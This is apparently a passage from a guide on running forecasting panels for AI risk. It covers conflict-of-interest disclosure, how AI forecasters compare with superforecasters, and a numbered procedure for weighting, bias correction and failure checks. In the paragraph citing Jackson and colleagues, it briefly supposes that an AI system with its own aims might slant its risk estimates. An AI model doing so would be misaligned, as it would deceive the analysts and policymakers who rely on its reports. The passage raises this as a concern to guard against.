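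A reasonable compromise is to let employees of AI companies take part, but ask all panel members to declare their employers, shareholdings and funding, including safety researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI. The panel should then publish its pooled forecast with and without the members who have a stake. This comparison matters most for forecasts of extinction, because scoring can't expose self-serving forecasts there as it eventually will on near-term questions.

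### AI forecasters on the panel

AI systems now match skilled people on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, which covers data series and prediction-market questions. In a contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual system.

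ForecastBench compares current AI systems with superforecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a two-year-old baseline can't support a claim that AI systems match superforecasters. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

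*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem, that a system could score well on ForecastBench by staying close to a good market price. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price. None, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten it. Staying close to a market price wouldn't help with an AI catastrophe question that has no reliable market.

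AI forecasters are also weakest on the questions where a panel on AI risk most needs help. Alexander reports that they underestimate AI progress much as people do, so adding them to a panel won't remove that bias. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did much worse on conditional questions, which risk models depend on. One such question is how likely an epidemic would be if AI gained a certain ability.

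Adding more AI forecasters is no substitute for choosing good ones. In the contest Wilson describes, a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question. Many systems also run on the same few models and are likely to make the same mistakes, so an analyst should treat them as one group rather than as hundreds of independent forecasters.

Performance weights are based on the assumption that the expert answering now is the one that earned the score, but developers replace their AI models every few months. Each new version needs its own track record, which has to come from questions that were still unresolved when it answered them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautions against tests on questions that have already resolved, because information about the answers can leak into the forecasts.

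Jackson and colleagues also object that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI means relying on the technology being assessed, a problem that accurate forecasts wouldn't remove. A system with its own aims might even slant its answers. Policymakers may also trust an AI system's estimate less than a human expert's, even when the system has the better record.

AI forecasters are still useful to panels. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds them, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. Human members can use that research to check base rates before they answer. For near-term questions, AI forecasters can also form a separate group whose weight depends on live scores. For questions about catastrophe, analysts should publish the AI forecasters' estimates separately and leave them out of the headline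 figure until the systems have a record on conditional questions.

### Steps to follow and signs of failure

The following procedure should suit most panels that have only a short record.

1. Sort the target questions into capability, adoption and harm, and by horizon, before looking at anyone's scores.
2. Score members on resolved questions of the same kind, and correct for shared trends.
3. Exclude members whose corrected statistical accuracy score is below 0.01, which should wrongly remove about one well-calibrated member in a hundred. Weight the others equally within their group.
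4. Switch to performance weights for near-term capability only after they have beaten equal weights on new questions.
5. Estimate the panel's shared bias for each kind of question, apply about half the correction, and publish the uncorrected forecast too.
6. For catastrophe, give the groups equal weight or state a value of λ, average the probabilities, and show what the geometric mean of odds would give.
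7. Recalculate the result without members who have a financial stake.

An analyst should check the bias correction and the weights each time a new set of questions resolves. If outcomes keep falling on the same side of the panel's median, the bias correction is too small or too large. With an unbiased panel, at least 10 of 12 independent outcomes would fall above the median only about 2% of the time. If leaving out one calibration question moves most of the weight from one member to another, there are too few questions to use performance weights. If the weighted forecast scores worse than the plain average on two new sets of questions in a row, the analyst should return to equal weights.

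Forecasts of harm need a different check because their outcomes may never occur. If panel members said an event would change their estimates, and the event occurs but their estimates stay the same, the analyst should ask them why before giving anyone more weight.
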